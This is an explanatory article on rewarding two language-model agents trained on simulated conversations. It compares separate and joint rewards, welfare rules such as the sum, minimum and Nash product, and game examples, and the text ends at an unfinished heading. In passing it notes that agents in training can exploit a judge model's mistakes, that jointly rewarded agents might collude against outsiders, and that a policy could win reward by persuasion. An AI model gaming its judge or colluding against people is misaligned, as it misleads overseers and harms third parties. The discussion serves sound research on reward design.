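# Joint or separate rewards for training two conversational agents

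## The choice: one reward for the pair or one for each speaker

In reinforcement learning, an AI model acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training program makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers can apply this method to whole conversations between two simulated speakers, each with its own role, private information and aims. They must then choose whether to give each speaker a separate reward, based on that speaker's own result, or give both a joint reward, based on one result for the pair.

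A negotiation over a used bike shows the difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. An agent acting for one employee, Celine, wanted about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair. The agent for another employee, Rowan, offered $55, and they settled on $65.

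Suppose Rowan would have paid up to $85 and Celine would have accepted as little as $35. Economists call these limits reservation prices. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give the buyer a score of b − p and the seller a score of p − s, where b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and p is the price. Both score zero if they reach no deal. At $65, Rowan scores 20 and Celine scores 30. The price cancels out of the sum of the two scores, (b − p) + (p − s) = b − s, so the total here is 50 at any price.

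Separate rewards therefore reinforce whatever the buyer said that lowered the price and whatever the seller said that kept it up. A summed reward, which adds the two scores into one joint reward, reinforces whatever helped the pair close a deal, regardless of the price. In a parallel run of the same market, a weaker model acting for Celine sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. With the limits assumed above, Celine's score drops from 30 to 3, but the sum is still 50. Some other ways of combining the scores do depend on how evenly the gain is split.

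### How a conversation becomes a training signal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word), given the text so far. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing what to say next. To train a policy on the bike negotiation, a program sets up the listing and each side's private limit, then samples a conversation. The speakers take turns, with each word drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, until they agree or run out of turns. The program then computes the reward.

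The raw score is hard to interpret because a gain of $10 might be excellent on a lamp and poor on a bike. Training programs therefore compare each conversation with others that began the same way, and the difference is called the advantage. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) run each starting situation K times and subtract from each run's score the average score of the other K − 1 runs. They compare whole conversations because drawing several continuations at every turn soon takes too much computation, as each turn creates a new text to continue from.

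Three invented runs of the bike negotiation, with the limits as before, give these figures:

| Result of the run | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Buyer's advantage, separate reward | Seller's advantage, separate reward | Advantage for both, summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $55 | 30 | 20 | +25 | 0 | +25 |
| Deal at $75 | 10 | 40 | −5 | +30 | +25 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | −20 | −30 | −50 |

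The last step updates the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. For every word a speaker used, the program computes the small change to the weights that would make that word more probable in that context, multiplies the change by the advantage, and applies it. In symbols, the weights move in the direction Σ A · ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the word, s is the conversation up to that point, π(a | s) is the policy's probability for the word, and A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the word more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The updated policy then produces new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

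The separate reward thus slightly discourages what the buyer said in the $75 run, even though a deal at $75 was better for the buyer than no deal. The summed reward encourages both speakers equally in both deals. Under either scheme, if the only reward comes at the end, it encourages or discourages everything a speaker said equally, including mistakes. Working out which words led to the result is a separate problem called credit assignment.

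### Self-play

Training the policy also requires a conversation partner. Bergemann and colleagues trained their models against a stronger commercial model, an opponent that stayed fixed during training. The common alternative is self-play, in which a model converses with itself or with copies of itself, and each role has different instructions and private information.

Separate rewards do not require separate models. In self-play with separate rewards, a single set of weights is updated using the buyer's score for the buyer's lines and the seller's score for the seller's lines. The training program needs both scores to compute a joint reward, but the speakers don't have to see them both. Piche and colleagues make the same point about their method, which uses the partner's results during training but produces a model that later sees only its own side.

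A known weakness of self-play is that the partner changes whenever the learner does, so a model can become good against its latest self and bad against older versions. To address this, Piche and colleagues store earlier versions and, with a set probability, draw the partner from the store instead of using the current model. Each stored version is a small set of add-on weights, so the store takes little memory.

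### Common interest, conflict and the cases between

How much the choice of reward matters depends on how the speakers' interests relate. Two speakers who see different halves of a map and must find one route share the same interest, so their scores always match. Ranking conversations by either speaker's score or by the total gives the same order, so separate and summed rewards favor the same behavior. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and the players gain nothing by cooperating, as Piche and colleagues note. A summed reward also provides no training signal in such a game, because the total never varies and every advantage is therefore zero.

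Most conversations that people would want to simulate involve both shared and opposing interests. Rowan's and Celine's agents are both trying to reach a deal, but Rowan's is trying to lower the price and Celine's is trying to raise it. Economists separate the shared interests from the opposing ones with the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A deal at any price between $35 and $85 is a Pareto improvement over no deal, but lowering the price from $65 to $55 is not, because Celine loses the $10 that Rowan gains.

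Rowan's agent had also offered to include some paintings. Suppose one of them is worth $5 to Rowan and $20 to Celine. Adding it to the $65 deal raises the total score from 50 to 65 but lowers Rowan's own score from 20 to 15. If the price also drops to $55, Rowan scores 25 and Celine 40, so both do better than in the original deal. The summed reward is 65 with or without the price cut, so only the separate reward gives Rowan's agent a reason to hold out for the lower price.

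The hard case is the social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do so. Piche and colleagues use a game of dividing hats, books and balls in which each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player. Both state how many they claim, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game shares the items out in proportion to the claims. Take ten hats, worth 10 each to the first speaker and 1 to the second, and ten books with the values reversed, and leave the balls aside. The scores, first speaker's before second's, come out as follows:

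| | Second speaker claims only the books | Second speaker claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker claims only the hats | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| First speaker claims everything | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

Whatever the partner does, claiming everything gains a speaker 5 points and loses the partner 50. If both speakers do this, each ends with 55 points instead of 100. Rewarding the pair's total removes the incentive, since each greedy claim lowers the total by 45. But a speaker who shows restraint towards everyone is easy to exploit, and partners outside training may well be greedy. Piche and colleagues therefore look for both high total welfare and a readiness to stop cooperating with a partner who has shown that it won't cooperate.

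Talk also lets speakers lie, a difficulty that their game *Trust-and-Split* isolates. Each speaker holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands together determine how much each speaker values a pile of coins. Each sends one message and then proposes a split. A speaker can report its hand truthfully and give way when the coins are worth more to the other, or it can bluff. The game reveals both hands before the next round, so the partner can respond to a lie, but only after the liar has benefited from it once.

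### Whose values?

The two speakers can have different "values" in at least three senses of the word, and *Project Deal* contains all three.

The first is the goal of an assigned persona. Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy who would be much happier if he got what he was haggling for, and the agent played the part throughout. In a simulated negotiation, the persona's goal is usually a number, such as the reservation price Bergemann and colleagues give each side.

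An agent may also represent a real person, whose interests can differ from the goal the agent is assigned. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study AI agents in markets, define such agents as systems that pursue goals on behalf of human principals. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat with each. The agent's ranking of two books matched its person's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of that market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their people, and less to how they traded.

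Finally, a model has dispositions, habits from training that persist whatever role it is given. An employee named Mikaela told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it picked 19 ping-pong balls. It is hard to tell whether that was a preference or another performance. The effect of training is clearer in the bargaining. Participants who asked for aggressive tactics did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, and in the book market the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Part of the difference between models must be skill, though, so it is weak evidence about dispositions alone.

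A training reward measures only the assigned goal, because that is all the designer has written down. It reflects a represented person's interests only as far as that goal captures them. Training changes the model's dispositions, which remain when it later speaks for someone else.

Two similar names refer to other work. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) uses "joint preference optimisation" for a way of learning from human annotators who compare pairs of instructions and responses. "Collective preference optimisation" concerns merging judgements from annotators who disagree, a problem that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) surveys.

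### Agents that already bargain

MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle large numbers of supplier deals. *PieArena* (2026) found that several AI agents matched or beat top students on negotiation cases from business-school courses.

On December 5, 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, Newsroom America, 2026). The notice did not identify the models or the winner, but its figures match the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, had published in April. Every model played buyer and seller against every other. The most successful model opened with an aggressive price and then conceded in measured steps. It had both the largest share of the available gain and the highest rate of deals. A model that conceded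 quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures. When price was the only issue, hard bargaining did not make agreement less likely. However, five models are a small sample, and a game with a single price does not allow trades like the one with the painting.

People may not notice how their agents divide the gains. *Project Deal* ran its market four times, twice with only a stronger Claude model and twice with a mix of that model and a weaker one. From the 161 items that sold at least twice across the runs, Anthropic estimates that the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the balanced midpoint. If people can't tell a good bargain from a poor one, they are unlikely to correct whatever division of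 the gains the training has favoured.

The choice is therefore up to whoever designs the reward, and designers have different clients. A firm that sells an agent to one side of a deal has an obvious reason to reward the agent for that side's score. A marketplace whose agents serve both buyers and sellers has more reason to reward the pair jointly, but the two agents might then learn to collude against people outside the conversation.

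## Scoring each speaker and combining the scores

Before a training program can reward the speakers, separately or jointly, it needs a score for how well each one did. Scoring was easy in the bike negotiation because the speakers cared only about money. For other conversations, designers write a table of points, have another model judge the transcript, or train a reward model on people's choices.

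### Point tables

A point table lists what each outcome is worth to a speaker. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, trained agents on another game of dividing books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item, and its score is the total value of the items it gets. No player can score more than 10, and both score zero if they fail to agree. A program can compute these scores exactly, and nothing the speakers say can change what an outcome is worth.

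*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to contracts with several terms, such as rent and lease length. Each side has a private monetary value for each term. A term that is worth more to one side than it costs the other raises the pair's total, as the painting did in the bike negotiation. In the paper's tests, models usually reached agreement but often missed such trades.

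A table covers only what its author thought to list, so a deal won by bluffing earns the same points as an honest one. The usual tables also score each term separately and add up the points, which ignores cases where the value of one term depends on another. Many conversations, such as an apology between friends, have no list of outcomes to score.

### Judge models

For open-ended conversations, a language model can read the transcript and rate each speaker. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented scheme, which uses 90 social scenarios and 40 characters with personalities, occupations and secrets. In one scenario, a character is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Afterwards, a judge rates each character on seven dimensions. The last column below shows the correlation between people's ratings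 and those of GPT-4, the judge in 2023, when models played the characters. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
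| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept private what it wanted to | 0.22 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its relationships improved or got worse | 0.56 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it respected norms and laws | 0.33 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 0.62 |

GPT-4 thus judged goals fairly well but secrets poorly. When its scores differed from people's, they were more often too high than too low. Newer judges may do better, but a designer would have to check them again on each dimension.

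The overall SOTOPIA score is the plain mean of the seven dimension scores (*LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, 2025), so a point of believability counts as much as a point of goal completion. The best and worst of the four models that Zhou and colleagues compared differed by 3.5 points on goals and 3.1 on believability, but by less than 0.1 on secrets and on social rules. A reward based on the mean would therefore give a speaker almost as much credit for sounding natural as for getting what its character wanted.

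The mean also makes separate and joint rewards harder to tell apart. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rewards each speaker with its own combined score on the seven dimensions, with GPT-5 as the judge. This reward is separate, but it includes the relationship, which the two speakers share, so a speaker can raise its own score by treating its partner well. Scoring only the goals would give a cleaner comparison of separate and joint rewards.

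A judge's other weakness is that speakers in training can learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

The third method is to ask people which of two outcomes or replies they prefer and train a model to predict their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score r and sets the probability that someone prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If people choose A 73% of the time, its score is 1 point higher than B's, and if they choose it 88% of the time, its score is 2 points higher.

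Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the model has no natural zero, and its scores don't show how good "no deal" is unless raters also compared deals with no deal. The size of a point depends on how consistently raters choose, so two speakers' reward models can have different scales merely because one set of raters was more careful.

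Pooling comparisons from raters who disagree can also favour the deal with the lower average value. Suppose three raters each value deal A 1 point more than deal B, and a fourth values B 10 points more than A. Under the formula, A wins about 55% of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores A higher, although B's average value is 1.75 points higher. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that comparisons alone do not always identify average welfare, and they propose a policy that takes account of the user's group. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) similarly criticises current methods for treating disagreement between raters as noise. For two simulated speakers, it is therefore better to collect comparisons separately from each speaker's point of view and to include "no deal" among the options.

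### Fixing the values before the talk

In one scenario that Jiang and colleagues used, Alex wants fried chicken for dinner and Sam is trying to eat more healthily. One of them suggests fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. If Sam agrees and ends the conversation delighted, a judge who scores Sam's final mood would give full marks, but a judge who scores against the goal written down before the conversation would give a lower score.

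The difference matters most when one policy plays both parts and receives a joint reward. If the score is based on the speakers' final wishes, the policy can raise it by making Alex more persuasive or Sam easier to persuade, without finding a better dinner. The judge should therefore see the original description of each speaker's values. The judge may also be open to persuasion. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested how language models allocate resources and found that social persuasion readily changed their allocations.

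A related failure occurred in *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to draw up a small table of payoffs for the user and itself before it answers. During training, the model sometimes gave both sides the same payoff in every cell, which left no conflict to resolve. Zhu and colleagues added a rule against this, and they chose the weights in their own welfare scores before training began. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps each speaker's persona fixed for the whole conversation, which makes it clearer what led to the result.

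A speaker with fixed values can still learn facts. If Rowan hears that the bike's brakes have failed, he should offer less. The scenario can allow for this by listing his limit as, say, $85 with working brakes and $60 without. True information then changes his behaviour without changing the values used to score him. The drawback is that people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds about what they want, and a fixed score counts that as a loss. This is usually acceptable, because a training program can't reliably tell good reasons from manipulation.

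### Five ways to combine two scores

Suppose two simulated friends, Ana and Ben, are planning a week's holiday, and neither can pay the other to give way. Ana loves hiking and Ben prefers museums. If they can't agree, they stay at home, which is worth 2 points to each. Plan Z is all hiking and gives Ana 12 points and Ben 1. Plan X includes a little time in museums and gives Ana 9 and Ben 3. Plan Y splits the week more evenly and gives Ana 6 and Ben 5.

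Write u₁ and u₂ for Ana's and Ben's scores, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets at home. Economists call the pair (d₁, d₂) the disagreement point. Three common rules give these scores for the pair:

| Rule | Formula | Home (2, 2) | X (9, 3) | Y (6, 5) | Z (12, 1) | Best | Best if Ben's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ | 4 | 12 | 11 | 13 | Z | Y |
| Minimum | min(u₁, u₂) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Y | X |
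| Nash product | (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 0 | 7 | 12 | −10 | Y | Y |

The sum is highest for Z, although Ben would prefer staying at home to Z. The minimum is the lower of the two scores, and the Nash product multiplies the two speakers' gains over staying at home. Both are highest for Y.

The last column shows the effect of scoring Ben's preferences out of 30 instead of 10. His scores become 6 at home, 9 for X, 15 for Y and 3 for Z. His preferences haven't changed, but Y now has the highest sum. X now has the highest minimum, because Ana has the lower score under Y. The Nash products all triple, to 21 for X, 36 for Y and −30 for Z, so their order stays the same.

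With a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, the designer decides how much each speaker counts. If Ana's weight is 1, the best plan is Z when Ben's weight is below 1.5 and Y when it is above. No weight makes X the single best plan, because its scores are halfway between those of Y and Z. More generally, a weighted sum tends to favour extreme deals over compromises between them.

With an outside standard, a judge gives the result a single mark, J(outcome), by its own criterion and ignores both speakers' scores. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, for instance, have a model mark the final agreement from 0 to 5 against a standard called Collective Agency, with zero for no agreement. Tripling Ben's scores would not change the mark, and tripling his enjoyment of museums would change it only if the judge's criterion took that enjoyment into account.

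### What Nash proved

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash derives the product rule from a few general conditions. He starts with each person's preferences among gambles, such as a coin toss between two cars. If those preferences are consistent, each outcome can be given a number, called a utility, so that the utility of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. The unit and zero of a person's utilities are arbitrary, since if u describes the person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash sets each person's zero at no cooperation, which leaves only the units arbitrary.

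Nash also assumes that the two people can agree on a gamble between deals, and that at least one possible deal benefits both. The solution must then meet three conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If some of the other deals disappear, the solution stays the same. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.

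Only the deal with the largest product of gains satisfies all three. To prove it, Nash chooses the units so that this deal gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing in a small chance of such a deal would push the product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. In that set, the first and third conditions leave only the deal (1, 1). The second condition then makes it the solution for the original, smaller set as well. (If Ana and Ben could use gambles, their exact solution would be an 11/12 chance of Y and a 1/12 chance of X, with a product of 12.04 instead of 12.)

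Nash's example shows how this differs from adding the gains. Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a total of 17. Other swaps total 18. In one, Bill gains 14 and Jack 4, and in another, Bill gains 18 and Jack nothing. Adding the gains ranks those two swaps equally.

When money can change hands and counts equally for both sides, scoring by the product of their gains differs from scoring by the sum only in how it ranks prices. In the bike negotiation, the product is highest at $60, where Rowan and Celine each gain 25. It is 625 at that price, 600 at the actual price of $65, and 141 at the $38 the weaker model got. The sum is 50 at all three prices. The best deal under either rule includes the painting.

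Nash assumes that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Simulated speakers with private information don't meet that description, so the theorem doesn't predict what deal they will reach. But the training program has access to both scores and can base the reward on their product.

The second condition is the most controversial, and *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against it. In the holiday example, Y would remain the solution even if X were impossible. One might think that what Ana gives up by not getting X should affect the solution.

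The product also favours a speaker with a better fallback. If staying at home were worth 5 to Ana instead of 2, the products would be 4 for X and 3 for Y, and she would get more hiking. That seems reasonable if she has a good alternative, but less so if she has simply threatened to ruin the week for Ben.

### What Harsanyi proved

The best-known argument for adding the scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves restates it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The argument assumes that each person's ranking of gambles is consistent in Nash's sense, and so is the overall ranking of what is better for everyone taken together. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good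 overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. The overall score must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

If the overall score depends only on the speakers' scores, it must be linear in them, like w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. This is because a coin toss between two deals gives each speaker the average of their scores for those deals, and the overall score of the toss must also be the average of the deals' overall scores.

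The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, and it doesn't rule out plan Z. Ben prefers staying at home to Z but Ana doesn't, so the assumption about what is better for everyone doesn't apply. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds the assumption that the overall ranking treats everyone symmetrically, derives an unweighted sum, and uses that sum to justify reward models that add up the utilities of many users. But symmetrical treatment is well defined only once everyone's scores are in the same unit.

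Two other critics, Amartya Sen and John Weymark, argue that numbers derived from choices among gambles may not measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that the older idea of well-being was never precise enough to settle which numbers are right. This matters to a designer because training maximises the average reward. Under separate or summed rewards, training therefore treats a guaranteed 5 points as equal to an even chance of 10 or nothing, so whoever writes the point table has to choose values for which the two are equally good.

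Harsanyi's theorem also implies that the other rules can favour an option that both speakers like less. Compare a certain result of (4, 4) with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each speaker can expect 5 points from the coin toss, so both would prefer it. But the minimum and the product of the scores are zero whichever way the coin lands, so a program that applies either rule to each conversation will rank (4, 4) higher. A designer might still want (4, 4), because someone who uses an agent only once gets no benefit from the average.

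The alternative is to first average each speaker's score over many conversations and then take the minimum, which would favour the coin toss. MaxMin-RLHF does this for groups of people with different preferences, training a language model to maximise the average reward of the worst-served group. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats this approach as the extreme case of a family of rules. *MPO* (2025) notes that methods of this kind need several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

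### Can the scores be compared?

Many economists and philosophers have doubted that one person's utilities can be compared with another's, because each person's utilities have an arbitrary unit and zero. If they can't be compared, the claim "Ana gains more than Ben loses" and the sum of their utilities are both meaningless. Using the minimum requires even more comparability, because it depends on which speaker is worse off. The Nash product requires only each speaker's own scores, including the score for no deal.

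In a simulation, the designer writes both tables and can declare that a point is worth the same to each speaker. Kwon and colleagues in effect do so by limiting every player to 10 points. The objection is stronger when the speakers stand for real people. Liu and colleagues measure both sides in money, which gives them a common unit, but a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The summed reward then favours whoever can afford to pay more.

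Another common solution is to rescale each speaker's scores so that no deal is 0 and the speaker's best possible result is 1. Adding the rescaled scores gives 1.03 for X, 1.4 for Y and 0.67 for Z, so Y is best, and tripling Ben's scale no longer matters. Now suppose the friends could also take a museum-only holiday worth 0 to Ana and 17 to Ben. Ana would never accept it, but including it shrinks Ben's other rescaled scores, and the totals become 0.77 for X, 0.6 for Y, 0.93 for Z and 0.8 for the new plan. Z is now best, although it is the plan Ben likes least. Nash's second condition excludes this kind of result.

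Scale can also affect training when the ranking stays the same. If every Nash product triples, every advantage triples too, and the program changes the model's weights three times as much. Anantaprayoon and colleagues divide each advantage by the spread of rewards among conversations that began the same way, which almost entirely cancels the effect of such scaling.

### Which rules reward outcomes both speakers value

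A plain sum rewards only a large total. The simplest fix is to let either speaker veto a deal. Liu and colleagues, for example, count a contract as valid only if neither side ends up below zero. If each speaker can veto any deal that scores below their no-deal score, Z is ruled out and X has the highest remaining sum. X is worth 1 point more to Ben than staying at home. Both speakers then gain something, but the score still doesn't depend on how the gain is divided.

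The minimum score protects the worse-off speaker but ignores the disagreement point. If Ana could score 8 by staying at home, the minimum would still favour Y, which gives her 6. Using the smaller of the two gains instead of the smaller score fixes this. With either version, the reward doesn't rise when only the better-off speaker improves. For example, if a version of Y gave Ana 9 points and Ben the same 5, the minimum score would still be 5.

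The Nash product also rewards that improvement. At Y, where Ana has gained 4 and Ben 3, another point for Ana adds 3 to the product and another point for Ben adds 4, so a point counts for more when it goes to the speaker who has gained less. If both speakers do worse than they would with no deal, their losses multiply to a positive number, and a very bad outcome can get a high score. The program should therefore give zero whenever either gain is negative.

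*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, compares the rules on the game of Chicken, in which each player hopes the other will give way. According to the paper, the sum often ranks mutual cooperation equal to an outcome in which only one player gives way. For example, if the scores are (3, 3) when both give way and (2, 4) when only one does, both outcomes add up to 6. The minimum and the Nash product rank mutual cooperation higher.

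X, Y and Z are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that none leaves room for a Pareto improvement, so a reward for Pareto-optimality alone would not distinguish between them. Kwon and colleagues tried adding a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals to an agent's own score. The agent reached agreement more often, but a smaller share of its agreements were Pareto-optimal. The researchers suspect the all-or-nothing bonus gave the agent too little to learn from. The Nash product has an advantage here because it rises with every further improvement once both speakers gain something.

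An outside standard rewards what both speakers value only if the standard includes it. Requiring the speakers to agree helps a little, but speakers trained to agree may accept poor terms. A language model judge can also have its own biases. In the allocation tests of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, models tended to favour large totals even when this caused severe inequality.

### Training with these rules

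Two studies used welfare functions in games with several players who don't hold conversations. In *Clean Up*, players pick apples but also have to spend time cleaning so that more will grow. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares ways of training five players in this game. The method chosen for its total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65, while the method chosen for its Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270. The second method gave nearly the same harvest, divided much more evenly. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model acting as researcher had to raise the lowest score in a similar game. It rewrote the players' instructions so that they took turns cleaning instead of leaving the job to the same few.

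In the closest work on conversation, Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise √(U × L), where U is a score for the user's welfare and L is a score for the model's. The square root doesn't change which single reply is best, but it can change which option has the higher average when results vary. For example, a product that is always 12 has a lower average than one that is equally likely to be 25 or 0, which averages 12.5. After taking square roots, the steady product has the higher average, 3.46 compared with 2.5.

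They compared this with training on an equal-weight sum and report that the product raised social welfare on all four of their tasks. They measured social welfare with the same product formula, however, which favours the model trained on it. Their figures for the two separate scores allow another check:

| Task | Trained on the sum: user + model | Trained on the product: user + model |
|---|---|---|
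| Mathematics | 0.292 + 0.626 = 0.918 | 0.417 + 0.611 = 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.397 + 0.780 = 1.177 | 0.465 + 0.753 = 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 + 0.798 = 1.416 | 0.656 + 0.816 = 1.472 |
| Safety | 0.620 + 0.804 = 1.424 | 0.622 + 0.824 = 1.446 |

The model trained on the product also has the higher sum on every task. This is encouraging for the product, but it also means that training on the sum didn't find the policy with the highest sum. The product may have been easier to learn from in this experiment.

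The two "sides" also have less to disagree about than Ana and Ben. Answer quality makes up half of the user's score and 40% of the model's, and much of the rest of the model's score is for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from a product of two welfare scores, but it doesn't show how the rule would work for two speakers who want different things.

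## What separate and joint rewards teach in the same game

To find out what each reward teaches, researchers have to keep the game the same and change only the reward. Piche and colleagues did this with language models in three games. Their results are easier to understand after a look at the update rule and a much simpler game.

### The term that a joint reward adds

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, write the separate-reward update for speaker 1 as

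E[ Σ γᵗ · A₁(t) · ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the update rule from the first section, with t marking the turn, so A₁(t) is speaker 1's advantage from turn t on. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later turns count for less, and E is an average over many conversations.

A summed reward replaces A₁(t) with A₁(t) + A₂(t), where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage. The update is then the separate-reward update plus one more term:

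E[ Σ γᵗ · A₂(t) · ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This term measures the effect of speaker 1's words on speaker 2's score. In the bike negotiation's $75 run, the term is +30, which changes the weight on the buyer's words from −5 to +25. If the buyer's words don't affect the seller's score, the term averages to zero and adds only noise.

Other joint rewards change the weight on this term. For small changes, the Nash product multiplies the partner's advantage by the speaker's own gain.

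### One model in both roles

In self-play, both speakers' scores update the same weights. That alone doesn't make the reward joint, because each score still applies only to that speaker's own words. A summed reward adds two cross terms, which apply A₂ to speaker 1's words and A₁ to speaker 2's words.

The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, shows how much they matter. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Piche and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's before the second's:

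| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. The player's average payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq. Increasing p therefore lowers the player's own payoff at a rate of 1 + q and raises the partner's at a rate of 4 − q.

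In self-play with one model, p and q are equal. At p = 0.5, the two rates are −1.5 and +3.5. A separate reward uses only the first rate, which is negative at every value of p, so training drives cooperation to 0. With a summed reward, training uses the sum of the two rates, 3 − 2p, and cooperation rises to 1 because that sum is positive at every value of p.

Shared weights can cause another problem when the two roles call for different behaviour. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to cooperate in grid-world games. Agents that shared one set of add-on weights drifted towards identical behaviour, because training averaged the conflicting updates from their roles. Giving each agent its own add-on weights let them specialise. These were movement games with a team reward, so the problem may be milder in conversations.

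### Counting part of the partner's payoff

Separate and summed rewards are the two ends of a scale. Suppose each player receives its own payoff plus a fraction w of the other's. A separate reward has w = 0 and a summed reward has w = 1. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, uses a similar parameter to describe games that mix shared and opposing interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's reward becomes:

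| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, so w must be above 2/3. It is the better reply to a defector when 5w > 1 + w, so w must be above 1/4. The second threshold is lower because a player who cooperates with a defector loses only 1 point and gives the partner 4, while a player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the partner 3.

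When w is below 1/4, both players defect, and when it is above 2/3, both cooperate. In between, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. For example, at w = 0.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 4.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, but against a defector it gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has become Chicken, which has two stable outcomes, each with one player always cooperating and the other always defecting.

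*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated Chicken, each for its own payoff. Each of the ten runs settled into one of the game's two lopsided outcomes. Each side's payoff averaged 2 across runs only because the winner varied from run to run.

A single policy that can't tell which role it is playing has to play both the same way. In the middle range, it settles on cooperating with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which is 2/3 at w = 0.5. Each side then earns about 2.56 of the original points, compared with 3 under full cooperation. But a conversational model reads its role in its instructions, so it could also learn, for example, that the seller always gives way. A designer who sets w = 0.5 as a compromise between the two rewards could therefore get one speaker that exploits the other.

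Giving the joint reward to only one side has the same result. Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded one agent with the sum of both payoffs and the other with only its own. This moved the game's equilibrium to an outcome where the first agent cooperates and the second defects.

### Three games for language models

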